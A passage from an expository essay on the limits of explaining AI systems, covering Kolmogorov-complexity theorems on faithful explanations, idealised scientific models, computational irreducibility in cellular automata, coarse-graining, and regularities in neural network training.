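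Reliabilists have to concede more to the degree view than Durán's criticism of transparency suggests. People have to understand the checks, know what went into the training data, and know what a system responds to well enough to recognise when conditions have changed. They need to see further inside to explain a result or repair a fault. Astronomers can accept the ring around Sagittarius A* without following every step of the imaging programs, but they cannot correct their simulations of the gas until they find out which assumption is wrong.

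## Can an explanation be both short and completely faithful?

Engineers who want to repair a system, and patients who want to know why software flagged a mole, need an explanation short enough to read. Ideally it would also be completely faithful, matching what the system does on every input. Researchers have recently proved theorems about when an explanation can be both. They use the length of a computer program to measure how much there is to explain.

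### The shortest program

The instruction "write 01 a million times" exactly reproduces a string of two million digits. If someone instead produces a string of that length by tossing a coin, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, almost certainly no instruction much shorter than the string itself will reproduce it.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. For the regular string, it is at most a few hundred bits. For the coin tosses, it is almost certainly about two million, because few strings have a program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each program produces only one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

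The choice of programming language changes a string's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. A more serious difficulty is that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. We can prove that a string's complexity is low by finding a short program that produces it, but a failed search doesn't show that the complexity is high. For example, the first million digits of pi look random, yet a few lines of code can calculate them.

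### A simpler explanation is wrong somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an AI system as a function f that turns inputs into outputs. An explanation is another function, g, which approximates f and is simple enough for people to understand. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as f on every input. Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem states that if

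K(g) < K(f) − c

then f and g give different outputs on at least one input. The constant c depends only on the type of computer.

If g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g). But K(g) is smaller than K(f) by assumption, so g must differ from f on at least one input. The shortest perfect explanation is therefore exactly as long as the shortest program for the system. Cilliers's premise that a complete model must be as complex as the system is correct if complexity means Kolmogorov complexity.

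The theorem doesn't determine how many inputs the explanation gets wrong. For example, a program could report whether a number of up to 1,000 binary digits is odd or even, but give the wrong answer for one number that its author picked by tossing coins. A completely faithful explanation has to include that number, which takes about 1,000 bits. The rule "look at the last digit" is far shorter and fails on one input out of roughly 10³⁰¹.

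The theorem also does not determine how large the error is. Rao then shows that the explanation's largest error across all inputs must be at least the smallest possible difference between two outputs. If the outputs are "yes" and "no", the explanation gets at least one answer wrong. If the outputs are probabilities with three decimal places, the smallest difference is 0.001, so the largest error may be as small as giving 0.801 for a mole that the network scored at 0.800. The result sets no minimum for the average error.

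Rao infers that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error, because the error becomes substantial as the gap in complexity grows. The proof doesn't support this, because the minimum error in the example stays at 0.001 however complicated the network is. The conclusion therefore holds only for a regulator who considers any error too much. Rao also suspects a contradiction in the European Union's AI Act, which requires "sufficient transparency" in accurate high-risk systems. But an explanation can be sufficient for a purpose without matching the system everywhere. Rao is more convincing in advising regulators to state how much error they will accept in an explanation, and to accept less where the risks are higher.

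### The price of accuracy

People who can accept some error need to know how long an explanation must be to keep the error within a given size, δ. Rao calls a function α-compressible if, for some constant c and every δ, an explanation of at most c·δ^(−α) bits keeps the error within δ. Halving the permitted error doubles this limit on length when α is 1 and multiplies it by eight when α is 3.

In many networks, the outputs can change only at a limited rate as the inputs change. Rao's recipe for such functions is to divide the possible inputs into a grid of small boxes and list one output for each box. The length of the list grows roughly as (L/δ)ᵈ, where L is the maximum rate of change, δ is the largest error allowed, and d is the number of inputs. If each input needs 100 intervals, a function of two inputs needs 10,000 boxes, and a function of ten inputs needs 10²⁰.

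The recipe proves that a list of this length is enough, but something much shorter may also be enough. Rao also states a minimum length for all functions of this kind, but it can't be right, because one of them always gives 0.5, and a few words describe it perfectly. Some of these functions do need very long explanations. For example, suppose a surface is divided into a million boxes, each with either a small bump or a small dip. An explanation precise enough to distinguish bumps from dips has to specify which one is in each box, so most of these surfaces need about a million bits.

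Random functions are hard to explain even roughly. Suppose a function takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, and coin tosses decide its answer to each of the million or so combinations. By Rao's counting argument, for nearly all such functions, any explanation that gets more than three quarters of the answers right must be at least about 180,000 bits long. Trained networks are different, since they could not do well on new examples without regularities to learn.

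Real data can also make explanations shorter. Rao gives the example of data with 1,000 measurements per case that vary in only about ten independent ways. The exponent in the length of the list is then 10 instead of 1,000. With ten intervals for each, the number of boxes falls from 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to ten billion, which is still far too many for anyone to read.

Explaining what a network does near a single input is easier. If its output changes slowly, "about 0.8" is a short and accurate description of how it scores one photograph and every slightly altered version of it. A doctor would not learn from this why the score is 0.8, so even a short and faithful explanation may be useless.

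### Good performance has a minimum length

Rao's theorem applies only if the system is complex to begin with. Someone could hope that engineers will one day build a simple system that performs just as well. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that there are tasks for which this is impossible. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program, the interpreter, can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output as accurately as anyone likes. For any such explanation,

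−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

With logarithms to base 2, every term is a number of bits:

- x is an input, such as a question, and y is an output, such as a good answer to it.
- Q(y|x) is the probability that the system responds to x with y. The term −log Q(y|x), the *log-perplexity*, is 0 if the system is certain to give y, and 3 if the probability is 1/8. A low value for good answers means good performance.
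- |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the largest number of bits that one character takes up. For plain English text, L is 7.
- 2 log(L|e| + 1) is a small allowance for marking where the explanation ends.
- C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x.
- c is a constant that does not depend on the system, the question or the answer. It is negative, which weakens the limit.

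The inequality holds because a faithful explanation can help compress the answer. Given the explanation and the question, a computer can calculate how probable each answer is. It can then assign short codes to probable answers and longer codes to improbable ones, so that an answer with a probability of 1/8 gets a code of about three bits. The explanation and the code together make up a program that produces the answer from the question, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest such program.

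Suppose the shortest program for a good answer has 10,000 bits and the system's log-perplexity is 2,000 bits. If we ignore c, the other two terms on the left must come to at least 8,000 bits. The allowance for marking the end contributes about 26 of these, so the explanation needs 7,974 bits:

7,974 ÷ 7 ≈ 1,140 characters

That is only about 200 words, which most people can read in a minute. An explanation of a single answer never has to be much longer than the answer itself, because a program can contain the answer word for word.

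An explanation of the whole system has to cover every question, so we can get a stronger limit by treating 1,000 questions as one long input and their answers as one long output. If the answers had nothing in common, their complexities would add up, and the explanation would need about 1.14 million characters, the length of a very long novel. But real answers share grammar and facts, which a program needs to contain only once, so the true minimum is lower by an amount nobody can calculate.

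The constant c can also remove the limit entirely. In Suzuki and Wang's proof, it subtracts three times the length of the interpreter, plus some smaller amounts. An interpreter of 3,000 bits, about ten lines of code, would subtract at least 9,000 bits, which is more than the 8,000 in the example. A program that turned ordinary English into exact probabilities would be much longer. The theorem therefore sets a limit only for systems that contain a very large amount of information, as language models probably do.

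### What the theorem limits

The weights of a model that anyone can download, together with the code that runs them, are already a complete and faithful description of it. But Suzuki and Wang calculate that even a small model, with seven billion weights of four bits each, comes to 28 billion bits. Someone reading day and night would get through about four billion bits of English a year. The record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000, or at most 233,000 bits. The theorem therefore limits accounts short enough to read, but people can still learn about a system by running it, testing it and proving particular facts about it.

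The theorem constrains the length of an explanation only when the complexity of the answers exceeds the system's log-perplexity, so complexity in the world makes an explanation long only to the extent that the system has learned it. The results of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about 10,000 bits, but even the best possible predictor has a log-perplexity of 10,000 bits, and the sentence "every toss is fifty-fifty" explains that predictor completely. A system that had memorised the results would have a log-perplexity of 0, and a faithful explanation of it would have to contain all of them.

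A system can contain a lot of information and still be easy to understand. Imagine a program that gives the telephone numbers of a million people. If the numbers are random and have ten digits each, a completely faithful explanation needs about 33 million bits. Yet anyone can understand how the program works, because it just looks up a name and gives the number beside it. In the Game of Life, by contrast, the rules are short but the patterns they produce are hard to explain. Suzuki and Wang assume only that people cannot take in a very long text. That is true, but people can understand the telephone program without reading the whole directory.

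A language model contains many facts, like a directory, but it also combines them in ways that nobody has fully described. Suzuki and Wang suspect that no short program could do the same job, because text-generating programs performed poorly until large models arrived. This is plausible, but a short program may exist that nobody has found, just as someone who saw only the digits of pi could miss the short program that generates them.

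The theorem supports the limit view on one point. If a system has absorbed enough information, no future method will produce an account of it that is both readable and completely faithful. This holds even for an observer who can see inside the system, because one can count its internal values as part of its output. Suzuki and Wang nevertheless recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts that matter for the use at hand, as a defender of the degree view would. They leave open how much of a system a short explanation can cover, and their theorem addresses how long an explanation must be but not how long it would take to find.

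In the other direction, *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves a conditional result about the models that people build from explanations. If one of these models performs nearly as well as the best of them, then with high probability at least one explanation is both faithful and useful by the paper's definitions. The theorem does not guarantee that the best model performs well.

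### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, draws a much stronger conclusion about large language models. The argument assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose someone could fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation would be a set of rules that people can read and that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
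3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system, a kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing experts and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules.
4. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore cannot cover everything the model does, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that no set of readable rules can capture.

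The argument uses "expert system" to mean both the rules that engineers wrote in the 1980s and any possible set of readable rules. The 1980s rules did fail to match language models, but the argument depends on the claim that no readable rules could match them. For centuries, ships' doctors wrote down rules for treating scurvy that did not work, although "eat citrus fruit" would have. Similarly, rules that researchers extract from a trained network might be much better than any that experts could dictate.

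"Readable" is ambiguous too. If it means that people can read each rule, a language model already consists of readable rules, such as "multiply this number by 0.5 and add it to that one", which together are exactly as capable as the model. If it means that a person can read the whole set, the argument could show at most that a complete explanation would be too long to read. Suzuki and Wang reach a similar conclusion without relying on the history of expert systems.

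Cheng replies that the real obstacle is not length, because separate rules, however many there are, cannot capture quantities that continuously depend on one another. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi* who cuts up oxen with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last stroke. But the equation for Ashby's wheel and spring fits on one line, and it relates position, speed and acceleration, which also continuously depend on one another. A language model also runs on a digital computer, which stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so the model already works by separate steps.

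Cheng also cites Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a language model could not fully explain itself. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some truths about numbers unprovable. The theorem does not prevent a program from describing itself. Programmers have written many short programs that print their own complete code.

Even if nobody could fully explain a language model, the unexplained part might not be the valuable part. Suppose a program converts temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit and also recites a million random digits on request. No short explanation of the whole program is completely faithful, because it would have to include the digits, but the useful part is one line of arithmetic. Cheng accepts that partial explanations of language models have scientific and safety value, which would be hard to understand if everything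 valuable in the models were beyond explanation. Still, the history of expert systems suggests that experts know a great deal they cannot put into words, a point the philosopher Michael Polanyi made in 1966.

### Understanding through falsehoods

If short explanations of complex systems are bound to be wrong somewhere, they may seem to be merely convenient fictions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of black boxes must be wrong, and that people should stop using such systems for high-stakes decisions. Sullivan (2024) replies in *SIDEs* that science has never demanded strict truth, since scientists deliberately build falsehoods, called idealisations, into their theories. The difficulty is telling idealised explanations from deceptive ones.

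Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, rejects an argument against methods such as LIME. LIME's weighted sum works differently from the network it is meant to explain, and it sometimes gives a different answer. Critics infer that it rationalises the network's decisions and probably gives little understanding of them. Fleisher accepts both facts but points out that they are also true of many good scientific models.

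One example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature above absolute zero, and R a constant. The model behind the law treats molecules as tiny spheres that take up almost no space and never attract one another, which is not true of any real gas. The van der Waals equation corrects both assumptions with two extra numbers that differ from gas to gas. For carbon dioxide in a warm room at normal pressure, the two equations differ by less than half a per cent. When the gas is compressed to a fiftieth of its volume at the same temperature, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 25 per cent higher than the van der Waals equation does. Students still learn something real from the simpler law, such as that heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure in proportion to its temperature.

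Fleisher also describes a model with much larger falsehoods, an example the philosopher Angela Potochnik discusses. Vampire bats must feed every night, and a bat that has fed will often regurgitate blood for one that has not. In 1984 the biologist Gerald Wilkinson showed that a repeated game can explain how this sharing evolved: bats that share with those that share in return do better in the long run. The model assumes that bats meet only in pairs, reproduce without sex and belong to an infinite population. These assumptions remove chance, so a successful strategy always spreads. A model of a real colony would include so many accidents that the advantage of sharing might be hard to see.

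Elgin (2022) argues in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* that scientists should leave such details out, because too much information hides the pattern. The book *True Enough* (2017) adds that scientists expect better models to replace current ones, but do not expect the plain truth to replace models altogether. If so, idealisation is more than a concession to limited minds. Elgin argues in *Models in Scientific Understanding* that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealised models to understand the patterns in flowing liquids or animal populations.

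Other philosophers object that the falsehoods in a model are merely convenient and that all the understanding comes from what is true in it. Someone who knows that gas molecules attract one another, but too weakly to matter at low pressure, understands gases better than someone who thinks they don't attract one another at all. This objection seems right, but it doesn't help the critics of short explanations, because both sides agree that an account can leave out most of the detail and still give understanding. They disagree only about whether the false parts contribute to that understanding.

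### When omissions matter

Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails and by how much, but people who use LIME often do not know how far they can alter a patient's record before the weighted sum stops matching the network. Fleisher's comparison therefore works best for explanations whose limits somebody has tested. Without such tests, a factor the explanation leaves out might matter as little as the attraction between molecules at low pressure, or it might be the reason for the decision.

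An explanation with high average accuracy can still fail often for a particular group. Suppose an explanation matches a network's output for 99.9 per cent of 100,000 patients and fails for the other 100. If those 100 have nothing in common, most doctors could accept the explanation as a general guide. But if they are all among 500 patients with a rare type of melanoma, the explanation fails for one in five of that group. Doctors who treat these patients need to know about the exception, even though it hardly changes the average.

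Averages are even less useful when somebody is looking for the exceptions. The program that reports odd and even numbers would almost never give its single wrong answer by chance. But if the program controlled a lock and the exceptional number opened it, a thief who knew that number could use it every time. The rule "look at the last digit" would then omit the fact the owner most needed.

An explanation can also match nearly all of a system's outputs and still be wrong about their cause. Suppose a bank's network refuses loans mainly because of applicants' postcodes, and people in the refused postcodes tend to have low incomes. A simple explanation that mentions only income will match most of the network's decisions. But an applicant who believes it, finds a better-paid job and applies again from the same address will probably be refused again. Fleisher argues that a bank fails in its duty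 to applicants if it names low income when the true reason was something else. The bank can test whether income is the reason by changing the income on an application, keeping the postcode the same and seeing whether the decision changes. It doesn't need a completely faithful account of the network to do this.

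## Can complex behaviour be predicted without simulating every step?

People can have a short, completely accurate description of a system and still need to do a great deal of work to predict its behaviour. Someone who knows the rules of the Game of Life may still have to carry out a thousand steps to find out what a pattern will look like after the thousandth. The physicist Stephen Wolfram thinks that nature is full of such processes. If he is right, some opacity comes from the time it takes to work out what even a short description implies.

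### A rule with no known shortcut

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change together by the same rule. In the automaton called rule 30, every cell in a row is white (0) or black (1), and its next colour depends on itself and its two neighbours:

- If the left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black when the cell itself or its right neighbour is black.
- If the left neighbour is black, the cell becomes black only when the cell itself and its right neighbour are both white.

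Starting from a single black cell, the first steps are:

```
Step 0          1
Step 1        1 1 1
Step 2      1 1 0 0 1
Step 3    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
Step 4  1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues to look random. In rule 254, by contrast, a cell becomes black if any of the three cells is black. A single black cell then grows into a solid stretch of 2n + 1 black cells after n steps, so anyone can describe the millionth row without working out the earlier rows.

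In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if predicting its outcome takes almost as many steps as the process itself. Rule 30 looks like a good candidate, but that is hard to prove. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), he offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about the centre column. One is whether finding the column's nth cell always takes work at least proportional to n. Running the automaton takes about n² cell updates, so even if the answer is yes, a much faster method could exist. Another question is whether the column ever starts to repeat. It does not in the first billion steps, but it could later.

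Mathematicians can overlook a shortcut for a long time. Until the 1990s they assumed that nobody could calculate a distant digit of pi without calculating all the earlier ones. Simon Plouffe found a way to do it in 1995, though Wolfram notes that the work still grows at least in proportion to the digit's position. Proving that a process has no shortcut requires ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. In *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (2026), Wolfram makes this manageable by testing every simple program up to a certain size. This identifies the fastest program within that size, but a larger one might be faster.

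### What is proved and what is conjectured

Mathematicians know more about rule 110, another automaton with a single row of black and white cells. Matthew Cook proved that it is *universal*, which means that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can. Some questions about its future are therefore undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly for every starting row.

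Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no program can predict, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts, so the prediction would be wrong. A program that could predict everything about every starting row of rule 110 could also be used to predict whether any program stops, so it can't exist either.

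Undecidability concerns the unlimited future. Wolfram's idea also applies to a finite step, such as the millionth, which anyone with a computer can find by running the automaton. A version of Turing's argument covers this case too. Suppose a predictor could work out in a thousand steps what any program would answer after a million. A program could run the predictor on itself and then give the opposite answer within its million steps, so the prediction would be wrong. Therefore no such shortcut works for all programs. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that rule 110 can simulate other computers without a drastic loss of speed, which rules out a drastic shortcut that works for all its starting rows.

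Neither argument shows that a particular row is hard to predict. A completely white row in rule 110 stays white for ever.

Wolfram's claim that irreducibility is common is a conjecture based on computer experiments with automata whose behaviour looks random or intricate. He sometimes concludes that almost nothing that looks complex to us can have an easy theory, but elsewhere in the same book he only "suspects" that traditional science has avoided irreducible systems. The best support for the conjecture is that some very simple systems are universal. In 2007 Alex Smith proved that a machine with two internal states and three symbols is universal. In *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, Noronha (2026) obtains rule 110 by alternating three trivial rules along a row. From random starting conditions, the row comes to behave like rule 110 more than 90 per cent of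 the time.

These results make it plausible that many natural systems could perform hard computations, but they do not show that such systems usually do. A computer that can run any program, for example, may be used only to display a clock.

### Emergence that only a simulation reveals

The philosopher Mark Bedau used the same idea to define emergence, the appearance of large-scale features that the parts do not have. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), he called a feature *weakly emergent* if simulation is the only way to derive it from the system's parts, their rules and the outside conditions.

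In the Game of Life, a well-known pattern of five live squares called the R-pentomino spreads and changes for 1,103 steps before settling into 116 live squares, in shapes that stand still, blink or drift away. All of this follows from the rules, so Bedau's definition fits Ashby's view that someone who knew enough about the parts could work out the whole. But no one seems to have found a way to get the number 1,103 without running the pattern.

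Bedau meant weak emergence to be a fact about the system rather than about what people know. This makes it hard to establish, because a derivation that nobody has found may still exist. "Only by simulation" is also less clear than it sounds, as a machine called Antihydra illustrates.

Antihydra is a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. It comes from the search for the longest time that a machine with six internal states can run before stopping. At certain moments its tape holds two blocks of 1s, of lengths a and n. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, give exact rules for getting from one such moment to the next, which amount to this:

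- If n is even, a goes up by 2 and n becomes 3n/2 + 2.
- If n is odd and a is above 0, a goes down by 1 and n becomes 3(n + 1)/2.
- If n is odd and a is 0, the machine stops.

The machine soon reaches a = 0 and n = 4. The next pairs (a, n) are (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23) and (5, 36), and these four calculations replace 908 steps of the machine. Since n grows by about half each time, a thousand such calculations replace more than 10³⁵⁰ steps, which no computer could carry out one by one.

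Even so, nobody knows whether Antihydra ever stops. If n is even about half the time, a grows by half a unit per calculation on average, so it will probably never fall back to 0, but this argument is not a proof. Dos Santos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built an AI system that found and proved similar rules for eleven other machines previously unanalysed in print. Nobody knows whether those machines stop either.

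Skipping steps can sometimes answer the question. According to the wiki of bbchallenge, a collaboration that studies such machines, a contributor showed in October 2026 that one of them stops after about 10¹⁹⁸ steps. The proof used a simulator that takes many steps at once, and a proof-checking program has verified that the simulator is correct. Many methods fall between a formula for the final answer and a step-by-step simulation, and people can learn a great deal about a process without a complete shortcut.

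### Giving up detail

The rules for Antihydra keep every detail of the tape. Physicists usually save work by coarse-graining, which gives up some detail. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2004) tests how far this works for the 256 "elementary" automata, which include rules 30 and 110.

They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single coarse cell. A table P, the projection, lists which coarse colour each kind of block gets. They then looked for a rule g for the coarse cells that satisfied

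P(fᴺ(x)) = g(P(x))

for every starting row x, where fᴺ means running the original rule f for N steps. In other words, running the original automaton for N steps and then zooming out must give the same row as zooming out first and running the coarse automaton for one step. They accepted no approximations.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's best example is rule 146, which produces a random-looking pattern. A white cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours is black, and a black cell stays black only if both its neighbours are. They grouped the cells in threes and called a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, in which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier.

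Under rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row one step earlier, five only from seven, and seven only from nine. So a block of three cells is all black after three steps exactly when it and the blocks of three on either side were all black at the start. We can therefore predict that a solid stretch of 300 black cells will disappear after about 150 steps, without tracking the irregular pattern around it.

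The coarse description loses all detail smaller than a solid block. Two blocks that both count as white may differ in their cells, and Israeli and Goldenfeld found that replacing one with the other can change the detailed pattern without limit in space and time, while the coarse row stays exactly the same. The lost detail is essential for working out the colour of a particular cell, but irrelevant to questions that are only about large black regions.

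Other coarse-grainings drop only differences that die out by themselves. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks of 12 cells in this way for rule 110. The coarse automaton keeps all the long-run behaviour of the original but is just as complex.

### How much does the success rate prove?

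Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules, but this did not make all 240 predictable. Some turned into rules about as complex as the originals, and others into rules that predict almost nothing of interest.

Rule 110 is the most important case, since it was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible. They found that it can never produce the block 01010. If we colour that block black and every other block of five cells white, the coarse row turns white after one step and stays white. This prediction is correct, but we learn from it only that 01010 will not appear. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call the result trivial. *Prediction* (2010) overstates it when it reports that their approach makes rule 110 "relatively simple and predictable".

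Israeli and Goldenfeld had a better example outside the elementary family, a universal automaton with 14 colours designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, who had left part of its rule table open. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps with the instruction to leave a cell unchanged, they could coarse-grain the automaton to one with four colours in which nothing ever changes. The coarse version correctly shows three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out everything that happens between them. So some features of a system can be easy to predict even when its details are undecidable.

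The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants, which swap left with right or black with white. These failures may be due to the difficulty of the search. The number of useful ways to assign two colours grows from 65,534 for a block of four cells to about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for a block of seven. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) searched all blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop, using a program that abandons assignments early if they cannot work. They found 56 new coarse-grainings between elementary rules, but none for the 16. They also note that mathematicians have no general method for proving that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size.

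Failure doesn't track complexity closely either. Rule 154 behaves fairly simply and resisted every attempt, while the universal rule 110 did not.

Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that almost every automaton can be coarse-grained if the blocks are large enough. A rule for huge blocks would need an enormous table, but a short program can generate that table from the original rule, so the table has a low Kolmogorov complexity for its size. In their experiments with random automata, those with low-complexity tables were much easier to coarse-grain. This was still true when they excluded the most lopsided colourings by requiring equal numbers of states to become black and white. They have no proof, however, and many of the successes predicted only that some block never appears.

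Wolfram had already allowed for pockets of "superficial reducibility" in irreducible systems, so the dispute is about how much of a system's behaviour these pockets cover. In rule 146, they cover what happens to every large black region, which is more than superficial for anyone who wants to predict those regions. Nobody in these searches found any such pockets in rule 30.

### Systems that nearly come apart

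In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon explained why coarse-graining often works better in nature than in rule 30. He argued that many complex systems are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that the parts within each subsystem affect one another strongly, while the subsystems affect one another only weakly. Organs made of cells, companies made of departments and molecules made of atoms are roughly like this.

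Simon's example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Suppose the temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves every ten minutes, and the difference between two rooms halves every ten hours. After two hours, the differences within each room have shrunk to 1/4,096 of what they were, but those between rooms have shrunk by only 13 per cent. Anyone predicting the next day's temperatures now needs only one temperature per room, rather than one per cubicle.

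In such a system, people can study each subsystem over a short time almost as if the others did not exist, and over a long time they need to know only the overall state of the others. Israeli and Goldenfeld had to search thousands of projections to find one that worked, whereas an engineer in Simon's building can see from the walls which cells to group together. Rule 30 has no such boundaries, because every cell affects its neighbours in the same way all along the row.

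Simon also gave a reason to expect such systems to be common. In his example, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts, and each time either adds a part, there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption. An unfinished piece falls apart when its maker puts it down. A watchmaker who assembles the whole watch in one go finishes about 44 watches in a million attempts. One who first builds stable units of ten parts finishes about nine units in ten attempts and loses little work when interrupted. Simon thought evolution favours stable units for the same reason.

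Simon's argument about how complex things arise from simpler ones is good, but it does not guarantee that the units stay separate. Parts that develop together can come to depend on one another. Lenhard and Winsberg argue that the modules of climate models do this. Simon also conceded that if some important complex systems are not nearly decomposable, people may largely fail to notice or understand them, which fits the view that opacity is a limit on knowledge. Scientists may therefore overestimate how common nearly decomposable systems are, because those are the ones they have managed to study.

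### Is the opacity of learning irreducible?

Neural networks pose the question afresh, because a training program adjusts all the weights together. Stein and Raidl treat training as a complex system that changes over time. Its state is the list of weights, its environment is the training data, and at each step every weight changes by the rule

new wᵢ = wᵢ − ε·gᵢ

where gᵢ measures how fast the error would rise if the weight wᵢ went up slightly, and ε is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Anyone who has the program, the data and the starting weights has a perfect description of the process. Stein and Raidl's argument for why people still don't understand it has four steps.

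In some systems, a small initial difference grows quickly. If we repeatedly replace a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), starting at 0.51 gives about 0.53 after ten rounds, while starting at 0.52 gives more than 0.99. Stein and Raidl grant that in neural networks the exact starting weights matter less than the recipe for drawing them at random. Yet changing one number in the recipe can determine whether a network learns at all, and experts usually find the right recipe by trial and error.

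Training involves feedback because the number gᵢ depends on all the other weights and changes as they do. Suppose a tiny network multiplies two weights and should produce 1. If the second weight is 0, a small change in the first has no effect on the error, so training leaves the first weight unchanged until the second one moves. With billions of weights, nobody can write down a useful formula for the whole course of training. Researchers therefore rely on experiments, which bring problems such as vague concepts, tests that favour the experimenters' own methods, and results that others cannot reproduce.

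How well a network learns to recognise shapes depends on when its training moves from easy examples to hard ones. In one experiment, changing a single training image in a way people couldn't see flipped a network's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

A network must respond to its data to learn, so engineers cannot simply remove this sensitivity. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible, and that trying to reduce it might be unrealistic except by building interpretable systems from the start. Cheng reports Wolfram's related view that requiring a learning system to be understandable would prevent it from using the power of irreducible computation.

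The last step is the weakest, because a property can be permanent without the opacity it causes being permanent, as two of Stein and Raidl's own examples show. The network that failed to learn comes from a 2015 paper by Kaiming He and colleagues, who could explain the failure. With the older recipe for setting the starting weights, the average square of the signals in their network halves at each layer, so after 30 layers it has fallen to about a billionth of its original value. Doubling the variance of the starting weights keeps the signals at the same strength. The invisible change to an image comes from 2017 work by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, who found it by calculating how strongly each training image influences an answer. This calculation let them predict an effect that nobody could have foreseen by looking at the image.

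### Regularities across training runs

Feedback can also make a process more regular, as a thermostat does. Suppose the error near its lowest point is Sw²/2, where w is the distance from that point along one direction and S measures how sharply the error curves. Each training step with learning rate ε then multiplies w by 1 − εS. The distance shrinks if S is below 2/ε, but above that threshold each step overshoots by more than the last. For a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200.

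In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when they trained networks on all the data at once, the sharpest curvature typically rose to about this threshold and then hovered there. The overshooting pushes the curvature back down. They could therefore predict where the curvature would settle from the learning rate alone, for networks of many designs. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2025), Cohen and another group of colleagues derived an equation for the path of the weights with the rapid oscillations averaged out. It closely matched the long-term course of real training runs. This is coarse-graining in time, of the sort that Stein and Raidl themselves recommend. So far the equation covers only training on all the data at once, whereas most large networks train on small random batches.

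*PolyPythias* (Oskar van der Wal and colleagues, 2025) directly tests how sensitive training is to a model's starting weights and the order of its data. It compares 50 training runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes. The runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which set both factors. Stein and Raidl count these factors among the main sources of opacity, yet the models went through much the same phases of learning and ended with similar abilities. The seed can still matter, since a few runs went badly wrong.

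Shikai Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, plotted how the error falls during training for models of different sizes. When they rescaled each curve so that the computation used and the final error both equalled 1, the curves matched so closely that the differences between them were smaller than those between repeated runs of a single model. The curves no longer matched when the researchers did not adjust the training settings properly for model size. Engineers who know roughly what final error a large run should reach can therefore use much smaller runs to predict its course, and notice early if something is going wrong.

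Stein and Raidl include the speed of learning among the things people do not understand, and these regularities have made it less opaque. They are much less useful for predicting what a network learns. Two networks with the same average error can make mistakes on different cases and for different reasons. The developer of the melanoma network might forecast a larger version's accuracy from small runs, but would still have to train and test it to find out whether it has learned to look for rulers.

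## Does full access to the parts settle how a system works?

A developer who wants to know what a network has learned can read every activation, remove any part and run the network again as often as necessary. Neuroscientists don't have this much access to a human brain, but many hope that bigger and better recordings will eventually show how brains work. Researchers can test that hope by trying the same methods on a device that people already understand.

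### The microprocessor experiment

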